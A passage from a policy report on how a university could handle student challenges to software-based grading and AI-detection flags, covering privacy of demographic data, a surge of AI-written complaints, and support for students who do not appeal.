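Comparing groups of students requires information about their language, disability or ethnicity. The office should keep this information separate from the case files, so that a reviewer deciding whether a student wrote an essay does not see it. Published tables should merge very small groups. If a course has only one blind student, a table showing one rejected challenge from a blind student identifies her to her classmates.

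After a set period, the office could delete names from its records and keep the rest. For example, it will still need to know in 2029 that a 2026 version of the software missed pages, but not whose pages they were.

### Overload and AI-written challenges

An easy form will attract more requests, and AI makes long requests easy to write. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, estimates that its workload has grown by 70% in three years. The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase* reports that AI contributed by helping more people file claims and by making claims longer and sometimes inaccurate. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* describes a small sample of cases in which up to a third of responses to its initial assessments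 seemed to be largely AI-written. Some of these responses were helpful, but others contained claims that took caseworkers a long time to check.

Pembroke (2026), in *Surge in data subject access requests for colleges fuelled by AI*, warns that AI-written requests for personal data, full of legal jargon and sweeping demands, could overwhelm colleges. Boymal (2025), in *What happens when AI writes the appeal*, describes a polite email to a colleague that contested a grade on every marking criterion in great detail.

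The university should not ban AI-written challenges. To enforce a ban, it would have to detect AI writing, and a student disputing a false AI flag could then be accused of using AI to write the complaint too. AI can also help students who are writing in a second language or have trouble organising their thoughts. A 200-word limit would solve most of the problem of long challenges, whether or not students used AI. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) suggests that agencies give people a simple prompt to help them write a short complaint in their own voice, saying what happened and what they want. The university could print a similar prompt beside the form.

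Boymal suggests asking students who appeal to explain what they learned, not just why they disagree. That could improve a conversation about feedback, but it makes little sense in a challenge, because the problem may lie with the software. In the geography student's case, the software had not read her report.

Reviewers can also save time in their replies. The law firm CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* says organisations usually do not have to answer every point in a long AI-written submission and should focus on the core issues. It advises caution about using AI to write the reply, because of the risks to confidentiality and accuracy. A student who asked for a person to review the case should also get a reply written by a person. If the university sends the detector's report and the first reader's notes at the start, fewer students will need to demand every document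 that mentions them.

These procedures don't help if the office receives too many weak challenges at once. It could then deal first with challenges that affect graduation, funding or a student's right to stay in the country, and tell the other students how long they will wait.

### Students who do not ask

A simple form reduces the advantage of having good advice but does not remove it. Law students are the most overrepresented group among those who complain to the OIA, which suggests they may be more confident with formal procedures. Of the students who complained in 2025, 42% disclosed a disability. Disabled students may have more to complain about, or better contact with advisers who know about the ombudsman, but complaint figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

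The public defenders in Jin and Salehi's study relied heavily on experts to find weaknesses in forensic software, but they struggled to find experts who were available and willing, and their offices often lacked the money to hire them. A first-year student cannot be expected to audit a detector if professional lawyers need that much help to question software. The university should have to show that its software was suitable for the work in question, and students should only have to say what seems wrong. Students should also have free access to an adviser who does not report to the office running the review.

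For the most serious outcomes, the university could start the review without waiting for a request, whenever software alone has produced a fail or a flag is about to delay somebody's degree. Texas does this for pupils just below a performance level. It would take more staff time than waiting for students to complain, but it would reach the student who saw the 38, assumed that the computer was right and registered for the resit.
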